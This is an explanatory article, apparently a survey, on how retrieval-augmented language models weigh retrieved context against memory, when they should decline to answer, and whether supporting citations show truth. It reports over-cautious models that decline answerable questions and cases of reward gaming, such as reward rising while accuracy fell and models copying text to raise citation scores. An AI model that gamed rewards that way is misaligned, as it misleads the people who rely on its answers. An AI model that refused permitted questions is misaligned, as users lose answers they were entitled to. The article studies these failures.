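The two rules score the same when 135π − 65 = 48π − 8, which gives π = 57/87, or about 66%. Following the context is the better rule only when more than that share of contexts are right. If fewer than about 17% are right, both rules do worse than declining every question.

These numbers are close to measured ones. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a "plain reader", which could use both the context and its own knowledge, scored 70.5 on right contexts and −63.9 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, a method that relies mainly on memory, scored 40.1 and −8.4. At these values, the two methods would score equally if about 65% of the contexts were right.

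Someone who knew π could always pick whichever of the two rules had the higher line. Their score would follow the memory-first line up to 66% and the steeper line after that, bending upward where the lines cross. Each further rule adds another line, and the upper edge of any set of straight lines is convex, meaning that it never bends downward. The best attainable score is therefore a convex curve, and any fixed rule falls below it except at values of π where that rule is optimal.

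This result is almost true by definition, because ignoring a relevant number can't be better than using it well. Pham and Tran call their propositions short consequences of Bayes' rule. The practical questions are how much a fixed rule loses and whether anyone can estimate π. The straight line also requires wrong contexts to be equally misleading everywhere. A forum joke about glue and a drug label with one altered digit are both wrong, but the label would probably mislead a model more often.

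### Why a large disagreement does not settle the matter

The same scoring determines when a system should answer. If its best candidate answer has probability q of being right, giving it scores q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. Declining scores 0, so the system should answer only if q is above one half. The threshold rises with the penalty for an error. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right one gained, as might be reasonable for drug doses, the system should answer only if q is above 75%.

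To estimate q when the context and the model's memory disagree, a system can start from how often each is right in such conflicts and then adjust for evidence about the question at hand. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the context is right and the memory wrong:

final odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the context is right) / P(evidence if the memory is right)

AdaCAD, a method from 2025, compares the model's predictions for the next word with and without the context. The more the two sets of predictions differ, the more it strengthens the context's influence. The idea is that a large difference means the context contains information the model lacks.

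But its measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, doesn't change when the two sets of predictions are swapped. Suppose one model is almost certain that the capital of Australia is Canberra and reads a document that names Sydney, while another is almost certain of Sydney and reads a document that names Canberra. The divergence is the same in both cases. A large divergence shows that the sources conflict, but the fraction in the formula equals 1, so the odds don't change.

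Pham and Tran checked this with Llama-3.1-8B. When the context was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.345 on questions that the model could answer correctly by itself and 0.343 on questions that it got wrong. On the 267 questions in the first group, the plain reader gave wrong answers to 20% and declined most of the rest, while AdaCAD gave wrong answers to 70%. Each was right only 12% to 13% of the time, so AdaCAD had mostly turned refusals into errors. When the context was right, however, AdaCAD scored highest of the existing methods tested with Llama.

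Huang explains how a method that boosts the words most dependent on a passage can increase both faithfulness and error. If the passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the word whose probability drops most when the passage is removed, so the method will make the error more likely.

The model's confidence in its own answer is more useful evidence, because it concerns only one of the two sources. Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a document's answer less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. They then had a program choose between the answers given with and without the document by comparing how high each answer's probability ranked among answers of the same kind. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also kept its own wrong answers more often when the document was right.

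### Changing only the context

To test their theory, Pham and Tran built a benchmark from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They paired each question with four different contexts and changed nothing else. One context was accurate, one lacked a fact needed for the answer, one replaced that fact with a wrong one, and one contained both the right fact and the wrong one. The main tests used 675 questions, or 2,700 combinations of question and context.

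From memory alone, Qwen answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly. Methods that follow the context scored between 67 and 71 with Qwen when the context was accurate, and between −61 and −74 when it was wrong. None of the thirteen existing methods did well on both kinds of context.

Allowing the model to use its own knowledge barely helped. On questions that Qwen could answer by itself, the plain reader gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time after reading a wrong context.

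Pham and Tran therefore have the model first write short notes from memory about the question and the retrieved facts. It does this six times, since a model tends to repeat what it has learned and vary what it guesses. A small trained program estimates how reliable each note is. The model then reports separately what the context contains and what it has learned. A second program, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and returns the most probable one only if its probability exceeds one half.

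The user tells the selector π, the share of contexts that are right. The selector learned from data in which that share was 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If the user enters 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, the selector multiplies the odds of every answer taken from the context by 9. Such an answer with a 40% chance of being right would then have an 86% chance.

With Qwen, the system scored 45.3 across the four kinds of context, while the best existing method scored 29.4. With Llama, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. Most of the improvement came from wrong contexts, where the system scored 17.9 with Qwen and the plain reader scored −63.9. The system scored lower on accurate contexts, 64.3 compared with 70.5.

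Pham and Tran also mixed accurate and wrong contexts in different proportions. At each proportion, they compared their system with whichever existing method did best, which favored the older methods because the best one was chosen after the results were known. With Qwen, the system led by about 26 points when 10% or 25% of contexts were right, by 21 when half were, and by an insignificant 1.5 when 99% were. Knowing the proportion, π, can't alone explain a lead over the best fixed rule at that proportion, so the system must also have had better evidence about individual questions. But the system was given the exact value of π, which someone running a real search service would have to estimate.

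Pham and Tran had developed the system on this benchmark, and it did worse on ClashEval, where they used altered documents for 89% of the questions and set π to 25% in advance. The Llama version scored −29.1, 11 points better than the plain reader but well below GenRead, a method that ignores the document and scored −9.5. Declining every question would have scored 0. The selector was overconfident, assigning an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

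The system also failed to help when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, the model alone was wrong 60% of the time. The Qwen version scored 2.0, while the plain reader scored 11.4. Raising π to 99%, so that the selector nearly always relied on the context, increased the system's score to 8.8.

### Reasons to follow the document anyway

People often use retrieval because the model can't answer reliably without it. A company's leave policy is private, and last night's football result is too recent to be in the training data. On the news questions in ClashEval, GPT-4o was right 8.8% of the time without an article and 97.1% of the time with an accurate one. A model that disregarded these articles would lose nearly all of that gain. For questions about fiction, such as Sherlock Holmes's address, the text may be the only standard for a correct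 answer.

A model's memory can also be out of date on subjects it seems to know. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave models a brief on a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, with figures on the population, buildings and amenities within walking distance. The figures came from current map data and a population dataset. The test labels each claim in a model's answer by whether it came from the brief or from training and, separately, by whether it is correct. An accurate statement from memory therefore doesn't count as evidence that the model used the brief. Perez also planted a false claim that the brief refuted, and found that how well models resisted it depended more on their family and generation than on their size.

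The user may want to know what is in the document even when it is wrong, as when they ask for a summary of an annual report. In Huang's example, the old name becomes the right answer if the question is who held the office according to the document.

### Switching with the user's request

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave models the same questions and documents under two different instructions. In strict mode, the instruction is to answer only from the documents. In truth mode, it is to give the factually correct answer, with a warning that the documents may be misleading. When a document is wrong, a model earns credit in strict mode for giving the document's answer and in truth mode for giving the true one. The instruction therefore determines which answer is right, which removes the contradiction between the earlier tests.

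With the instruction alone, models still relied too much on the documents. Without documents, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 91.5% of the questions in NQ-Swap, a set in which the documents contain substituted answers. With the misleading documents and the truth-mode instruction, it answered only 42.0% correctly. A method that Jin and colleagues call intent-guided decoding raised this to 77.0%.

The method first checks for a clear case. If the model gives consistent answers from memory to differently worded prompts and strongly prefers its remembered answer to the document's, the system uses the remembered answer. Otherwise it adjusts the model's predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

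p(final) ∝ p(user) × (p(context) / p(memory))^λ

The three probabilities on the right come from the user's original prompt, a prompt to follow the document, and a prompt to answer from memory. A positive λ favours the document and a negative one favours memory. The size of the disagreement between document and memory affects only how strongly the method intervenes, consistent with Pham and Tran's argument. The direction depends on which source gives the more confident prediction and on a starting level of trust in the document, set to 90% in strict mode and 30% in truth mode.

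The method also improved strict mode, where Qwen2.5-14B gave the document's answer to 81.0% of the NQ-Swap questions, up from 63.0%. In truth mode, the method reduced performance when the documents were accurate. The same model's accuracy on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, fell from 94.2% to 87.8%.

The starting trust of 30% is in effect a guess at π, and it is the same for documents from a medical reference or a joke forum. Jin and colleagues also specified the mode for every question in their tests. A person who types "how many rocks should I eat?" into a search engine does not select a mode, so the engine would need a sensible default.

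### When the document does not contain the answer

A retrieved page can also be accurate and relevant but lack the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving a model each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that lacks the key information. The model should answer in the first case and decline in the second. Because the question stays the same, a model cannot do well by always answering or always declining.

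Most of the 39 models tested answered too readily. Gemma-4-31B answered 23% of the time when the passage was insufficient and declined 7% of the time when it was sufficient. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rates were 28% and 6%. When it reasoned before answering, the first rose to 57% and the second fell to 2%. Olmo-3-7B was too cautious, answering 12% of the time when the passage was insufficient and declining 48% of the time when it was sufficient.

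Zhang and colleagues count a correct answer as an error if the passage lacks the information needed to give it. They call this "internal knowledge leakage". That is the right standard for a system that must answer only from a company's files, but elsewhere it would penalise true answers.

Thakur and colleagues allow models to use both sources and expect them to decline only when neither contains the answer. They gave 27 models access to the Minecraft wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They then wrote 300 questions about additions to the game that the wiki documented later, and checked whether the models might have learned the answers in training.

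One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, but not copper. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and would provide 0 points, but the item exists and provides 4. Qwen3 treated the absence of a fact from its sources as proof that the fact was false. Graders make the same mistake when they mark true but unsupported claims as errors.

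Without retrieval, models acknowledged that they lacked the answer to only 17.1% of these questions. Retrieving five passages raised this to 56.4%, even though none of the passages contained the answer. Letting the models ask for up to two more rounds of retrieval lowered it to 46.4%, while their accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (from 68.5% to 69.3%). In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about an unfamiliar creature called a Sulfur Cube. After further retrieval, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

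Larger models answered more questions correctly but were not significantly better at recognising what they did not know. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained to decline, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The prompt included no warning that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues have not tested whether one would stop models from denying that those items exist.

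## What a supporting quotation shows about truth

Few people who get an answer from a retrieval system will read every page behind it. A citation reduces the reading to one page and a quotation to a sentence or two, so anyone can quickly check whether the quoted text supports the answer. How strongly that support suggests the answer is true depends on where the quotation came from and how the system looked for it.

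### "According to this page"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines what makes a system's sentence "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). The system must supply a specific source with the sentence, and a typical listener must be willing to affirm "According to this source, ..." followed by the sentence. In the paper's example, the sentence is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968), but not his age. A listener can work out his age from those dates, so the sentence passes.

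The sentence must also be clear enough to check. If a system replies only "he was 25 years old", a listener needs the earlier conversation to know who "he" is and what happened when he was 25. Annotators therefore read each reply first, and saw the source only if they understood the reply. A reply failed if any detail in it was unsupported.

Rashkin and colleagues wanted to make it easier for designers and users to find out how far a source supports what a system writes. They deliberately avoided judging whether statements were true, and they left the quality of sources to separate measures.

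Ease of checking also matters in training, when people must rate thousands of answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to browse the web and answer questions with references. To assess accuracy, raters judged whether the references supported an answer's claims instead of whether the claims were true, so they didn't have to do their own research. Comparing two answers still took about ten minutes on average, and raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers also warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on the answers too much.

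### Answer first, quotation second

GopherCite, a system that DeepMind researchers built in 2022, shows what happens when a quotation becomes a condition of a good answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, started from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and puts text from the results into the model's input. The model writes a short answer, then the title of a page, then a quotation from that page. The probability of the whole output is therefore:

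P(answer and quotation) = P(answer) × P(quotation | answer)

Both terms on the right also depend on the question and the retrieved text. The model can use a page when it writes the answer, but it chooses the quotation afterward to fit that answer. WebGPT instead collected quotations while it browsed, then wrote an answer from them. In either case, only separate experiments can show whether the model relied on the page it cites.

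When GopherCite quotes, a program restricts it to text that appears word for word in a retrieved page. This prevents invented quotations but not irrelevant or misleading ones, so human raters also judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to show that the answer was correct.

An answer could be plausible or supported without being both. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why. When asked which West Yorkshire town on the River Aire has a rugby league team, GopherCite correctly answered Castleford, but its quotation mentioned only the team, so raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported.

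Menick and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. They used its scores for further training and to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. The best versions of the system gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the roughly one third of questions where its answers scored lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

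The reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the page, because the raters didn't see the rest either. A quotation could therefore score as well as a fair one even if the next paragraph of the page contradicted it.

### Supported, plausible and false

The researchers then tried GopherCite on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters saw the answers with their quotations and judged 59.3% to be both supported and plausible. In a separate test, raters saw the same answers without the quotations, next to lists of trusted correct and incorrect answers. They judged only 22.2% to be both truthful and informative.

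Although 59.3% of the answers were supported and plausible, only 22.4% were truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible, that leaves 36.9% of all answers that were supported and plausible but not truthful. So at least 62% of the supported and plausible answers (36.9 of 59.3) were not truthful.

Gopher, which gave no quotations, scored higher than GopherCite on truthfulness alone, at 31.0%. But TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and nearly 10% of Gopher's answers were truthful without being informative, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's. The two models gave answers that were both truthful and informative at almost the same rate, 21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite.

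For example, raters marked two of GopherCite's answers as supported and plausible, though neither is true of the real world. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do that.

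The Red Bull answer arguably isn't supported either. The page presents the claim that the drink gives you wings only as the company's slogan, so a strict rater using the "according to" test should reject the answer. The summary of the novel is a closer case, because its sentence about the fireman describes him burning houses, and only the title and context show that he is fictional. Lenient judgments of support may therefore explain part of the gap between 59.3% and 22.2%, but the results don't show how much.

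The raters' instructions required the quotation to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters also had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, which mixed truth into the measure of support. Two raters could see the same answer and quotation and correctly give different labels because one of them knew more. The instructions also told raters to assume that Wikipedia was always correct, so it is unclear what they should have done when they knew that a Wikipedia passage was wrong.

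The rule about known falsehoods should have kept answers like "wings" out of the supported group. The raters' comments suggest they could see that these claims weren't literally true. They apparently accepted them anyway because the quotation matched the answer so well.

### Nobody publishes the denial

Menick and colleagues saw a deeper problem than rater error. If no page in the search results states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, a model can quote the slogan to support the false answer "wings" but has nothing to quote for the true answer. Raters can then justify a "supported" rating only for the false answer, so a system that rewards supporting quotations may teach the model to give it.

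Choosing among candidate answers can have the same effect without further training. Suppose a model writes 16 candidates, of which 12 give the true answer but have no good quotation, and 4 are false but have a matching one. A reward model that has learned to prefer supported answers will probably choose one of the 4.

The argument applies only where it is hard to find a quotation that states the truth. That is the case for a slogan that no one takes literally, because nobody has a reason to debunk it. But many people believe the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, so writers have published articles debunking it. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it", which raters marked as true and supported.

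Even the Red Bull question has true answers that a page could support, such as "caffeine", but the model can't easily quote a direct denial. Other true claims are also hard to support with a quotation. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list the occupations of every president. A short passage is also unlikely to establish what share of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam".

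One remedy is to accept some claims without a quotation. WebGPT's raters counted a claim as supported if it had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, which would allow "Red Bull does not give you wings". But readers then can't check every claim against the text provided, and raters may disagree about what is common knowledge.

### What later training changed

More recent systems write long research reports with many citations, and language models now do much of the rating that people did for GopherCite. Many of these ratings still cover only support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a training method for research agents, uses one prompt to decide whether a sentence needs a citation and another to decide whether the cited text contains key information from it. Neither prompt covers whether the sentence is true.

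Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model on questions that have no single correct answer. A language model wrote grading criteria from the pages that the searches found and added new ones during training. The grader therefore has more information than the cited passage alone, so it may catch a claim that other pages contradict. But the criteria still come largely from retrieved pages, which may share an error. Shao and colleagues also note that a model can raise its citation score by copying retrieved text, since a copied sentence always has support. Their method can add a criterion that penalises this.

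Where the correct answer is known, training can reward both properties together. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on questions that require several linked facts. The reward for each attempt was:

reward = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × S

C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. S measures how many of the required facts the agent identified, supported with citations and connected to its answer, relative to the best attempt at the same question. A correct answer with no supported facts gets 0.7, and one with the best citations among those attempts gets 1. A wrong answer gets 0, however well the agent cites it.

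Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the citation reward even when the answer was wrong. The accuracy of their smaller model fell from 17.5% to 13.3% on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, and from 50.2% to 40.8% on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. The same model trained only on correctness scored 14.7% and 41.1%. So the citation reward improved accuracy only when it depended on a correct answer; otherwise the model did slightly worse than with no citation reward.

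Other work supports this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. It proposes giving side rewards only for correct answers. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) keeps separate rewards for support and correctness and adjusts their balance according to how often the model is right.

All of this depends on training questions with known answers, and even then only the final answer has to be correct. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a wrong intermediate fact can still earn credit if the cited pages support it.

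### How much a quotation raises the odds

Even an imperfect quotation can be useful evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often a system can find one for true claims than for false ones. By Bayes' rule, finding a quotation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of the two rates.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true, and a system can find a supporting quotation for 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. It finds quotations for 665 true claims and 180 false ones. Of these 845 claims, about 79% are true, so finding a quotation raises the chance that a claim is true only from 70% to about 79%.

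If the system finds quotations for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, it finds them for 630 true claims and 30 false ones, and the chance that a claim with a quotation is true rises to about 95%. The improvement comes from finding quotations for fewer false claims, since the rate for true claims has gone down slightly.

| Quotation found for true claims | Quotation found for false claims | Chance of truth if found | Chance of truth if not found |
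|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% | 21% |
| 5% | 60% | 16% | 85% |

In the first row, failing to find a quotation is much stronger evidence than finding one. If a system can support almost every true claim, readers have good reason to doubt any claim it can't support.

The last row represents questions like the one about Red Bull, where advertisements repeat the falsehood and almost nobody publishes the truth. For these questions, a supporting quotation is evidence against the claim. A reader who applied the first row's figures would trust the claim more after seeing the quotation, when they should trust it less.

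These calculations assume that someone has correctly judged whether the quotation supports the claim. If a program makes that judgment, its mistakes weaken the evidence further. Suppose the program accepts 90% of quotations that support their claims and 30% of those that don't, and that every claim in the first row comes with a quotation, whether or not it supports the claim. The program will then approve 87% of the true claims and 66% of the false ones, so its approval raises the probability that a claim is true to only about 75%.

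A program's accuracy on one set of claims may not carry over to another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers against human judgments of support. They measured how often a scorer ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. One entailment check scored 0.90 on a set of short claims but 0.53, barely above chance, on a set of long answers. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a grader, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four sets tested, at about 100 times the cost.

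### Searching until something fits

The more pages a system can search, the more likely it is that at least one of them supports a given falsehood. Suppose each page has a 1% chance of supporting a particular claim if the claim is true and a 0.1% chance if it is false, independently of the other pages. The chance that at least one of n pages supports a true claim is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and for a false claim it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With the same starting point of 70%, the results are:

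| Pages searched | Support found if true | Support found if false | Chance of truth if found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 94% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 79% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 70% |

The pages are equally reliable in every row. With 10,000 of them, a system can find support for almost anything, so a claim is about as likely to be true after support is found as it was before. Real pages aren't independent, because they copy one another and cover some subjects far more than others, but searching more of them should still make a supporting quotation weaker evidence.

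The order of events matters for the same reason. If someone picks one page at random and it happens to support the claim, the odds that the claim is true go up tenfold, because a true claim is ten times as likely as a false one to get that result. If a model has already produced its answer and a program then searches 1,000 pages for a match, the odds go up by a factor of only about 1.6. The reader may see the same quotation in both cases, so to judge how strong the evidence is, they would also need to know how many pages the program searched and what it would have done if it had found nothing.

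GopherCite falls between these two cases. It wrote the answer before the quotation, but it already had the retrieved text in its input and could quote only from that text. It then searched up to 64 candidates for the most convincing pair of answer and quotation.

The wording of a question can also bias the search. Nakano and colleagues wrote three questions about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. One was sceptical ("Could the moon landing really be fake?"), one was neutral, and one assumed the false belief was true ("Why did the government fake the moon landing?"). Questions that assumed the belief seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, although 60 questions were too few to be sure. This is possibly because a query containing a falsehood is more likely to find pages written by people who believe it.

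### Better sources and contrary evidence

Restricting the search to reliable sources makes a quotation stronger evidence because fewer false claims will have one, as in the earlier example, where the share fell from 60% to 10%. But some true claims also lose their support. When Menick and colleagues limited one version of GopherCite to Wikipedia, 74.8% of its answers to factual questions were supported and plausible, compared with 80.0% using Google's results. The difference is within the margin of error, but the questions came from a dataset built around Wikipedia articles, so the loss would probably be larger on other subjects. Menick and colleagues doubted that a list of approved sites could solve the problem, because even good sources contain errors and no list would cover every claim of interest.

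Readers need to know the source to judge its quality. GopherCite's raters saw the page's title but not its web address, while WebGPT's raters judged how trustworthy each reference was. On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, compared with 22% for GopherCite. Attention to sources may explain part of the difference, but WebGPT also started from a different model and could search repeatedly. WebGPT still sometimes used bad sources, and once answered that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

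A second source adds to the evidence only if its author didn't rely on the first. The satirical advice to eat rocks appeared on two pages, but the second was a copy of the first, so the two pages amount to one source.

Searching for contrary evidence helps because it can expose false claims that have supporting quotations. In the first example, 665 true claims and 180 false ones had quotations. Suppose a search finds reliable contrary evidence for 5% of these true claims and 70% of these false ones. That leaves about 632 true claims and 54 false ones, so a remaining claim has a 92% chance of being true, up from 79%. A claim for which the search finds contrary evidence has about a 21% chance of being true.

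Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggested using debate for this, with one model looking for evidence against another's claim. Debate could reveal that a quotation came from a single study that other researchers had failed to replicate. It would help less with the Red Bull slogan, because a search for pages denying it would probably find as little as the search for a true answer did.

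## Citation audits in legal research and web search

Many companies offer systems that attach citations to their answers, and outside researchers have audited several of them. Auditors usually report one main failure rate, but two systems with the same rate can fail in opposite ways. Some auditors check whether the answer is true, some check whether the citation supports it, and some combine both results in a single label.

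### A true statement with the wrong case

By early 2024, legal publishers were selling RAG tools to law firms, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such promises. They asked the LexisNexis tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided, so the citation was "hallucination-free" only in that the case exists.

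Magesh and colleagues used a stricter standard, which they illustrate with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" is correct, "no" is incorrect, and "I cannot answer that question" is a refusal. They then looked at the citations, but only for correct responses. A correct response is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. These labels determine the final result:

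| | Valid citation | Wrong citation | No citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

Refusals also count as incomplete.

Magesh and colleagues count a true statement about the right to marry as a hallucination if it cites *Miranda*, but only as incomplete if it cites nothing. They reason that a citation is itself a claim, so citing *Miranda* falsely implies that the case supports the right. Omitting the citation leaves the lawyer without an authority to rely on but implies nothing false. One drawback is that a vendor could lower its hallucination rate by deleting doubtful citations, without making any answer more useful.

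A second problem is that, in the bottom row of the table, a false answer that accurately reports a real case gets the same label as a false answer with no source. The hallucination rate therefore includes supported falsehoods, but the results don't show how many.

"Grounded" is also stricter here than "supported", because the cited case must be valid law for the question. A response can therefore be misgrounded even if the text of the case supports every word of it.

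### What the legal tools got wrong

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the main tests, so that they could not pick questions the tools were known to fail. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 about law that varies by place or has changed, 30 about simple facts, and 22 that contained a false assumption. Legal experts labelled every response by hand. Another labeller independently graded 48 of the responses and agreed with the final labels 85.4% of the time.

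| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered without documents. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI achieved it mostly by not giving complete answers. Almost half of the complete answers it gave were hallucinations (17 of 37). Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. The questions were deliberately hard, so hallucination rates in everyday use may be lower.

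The single label covers different kinds of error, as two of Westlaw's mistakes show. In one, the tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. Comparing the answer with the cited case would expose this error. In the other, the tool reported a ruling by a panel of judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, although a larger group of judges on the same court had since overruled the panel. The same comparison would not expose this error, because the panel's opinion does contain that ruling.

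Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each hallucination. An inapplicable authority, such as an overruled case or one from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI, 34% by Ask Practical Law AI and 23% by Westlaw. These figures are the study's closest measure of false claims that the cited source supports, but they are imprecise because a tool can also misreport what an inapplicable case says.

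### A valid case that describes an overruled one

In a trial before the main study, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* rather than *Casey* and relied on the description of *Casey* in that case. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and LexisNexis's own system for tracking whether cases are still good law marked it positively.

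A lawyer could click the link, find a real case in good standing, read a passage that matches the answer, and still misstate the law to a client. The lawyer would have to know what had happened to a different case to catch the error.

In the main study, Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake about the undue burden standard but cited different evidence. All three articles it cited discuss the overruling, and one has "the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title, so anyone who opened that article would have seen the problem immediately.

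Filtering out overruled cases does not solve this. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system adds citations after writing the text and suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, lawyers have the least help checking the claims most likely to be false.

### Later tests of legal tools

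These results describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests, so the study does not cover that version.

In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published a test with 200 US legal research questions. *VLAIR* scores accuracy and "authoritativeness", which concerns the support for a response, separately before combining them with a third criterion into a total, half of which is accuracy. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four products tested (ChatGPT and the specialist tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored within four points of one another and beat a group of human lawyers.

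The test can't show whether the 2024 products have improved, because the market leaders are missing from it (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will probably make the industry look better than it is.

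### Three scores for a web citation

Web search offers far more citations to audit. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called CiteTrace from 11,200 questions posted on 28 Stack Exchange forums. They chose subjects such as medicine, law and home improvement, where good answers take expertise and companies have something to sell. In March and April 2026, they gave every question to ten search-enabled models from five providers and downloaded the cited pages where they could. This produced 761,495 usable pairs, each a passage from an answer and the page cited for it.

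Seo and colleagues give each citation three scores from 1 to 5, and count a 1 or 2 as a failure:

- Fidelity is how well the page backs the passage, which is close to support. The failure rate was 30.6%.
- Suitability is how credible that type of publisher is on that subject. A forum page scores 5 on programming but 1 on medicine. The failure rate was 27.1%, rising to 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance.
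- Alignment is how well the purpose of the page fits the question. A page that promotes a product fails if the user wanted a fact. The failure rate was 5.1%.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did the classification. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on samples of 200.

Seo and colleagues describe the 30.6% as citations that "distort their sources", but in most of them the claim was simply missing from the page:

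| Fidelity label | Share of citations | Counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified (leaves out an important qualification) | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted (reverses what the page states) | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed (the page has only loosely related evidence) | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated (the claim is not on the page) | 24.5% | Yes |

A passage that reverses its source therefore does not count as a failure. Seo and colleagues use this definition because a reader who opens the page can at least find the relevant statement. If every citation without full support counted, the failure rate would be 38.8%.

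Some of the "fabricated" claims have support. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a US government page. The page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of 99.4%. Seo and colleagues present this as a fabrication because the page doesn't state the percentage. The page supports the figure by Rashkin and colleagues' standard, which lets a reader work out George Harrison's age from two dates. A model that often calculates or combines facts will look less faithful in CiteTrace than it is.

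### Faithful to a blog, or careless with an official report

Models that did well on fidelity often did badly on suitability. These are the failure rates for six of the ten:

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% |
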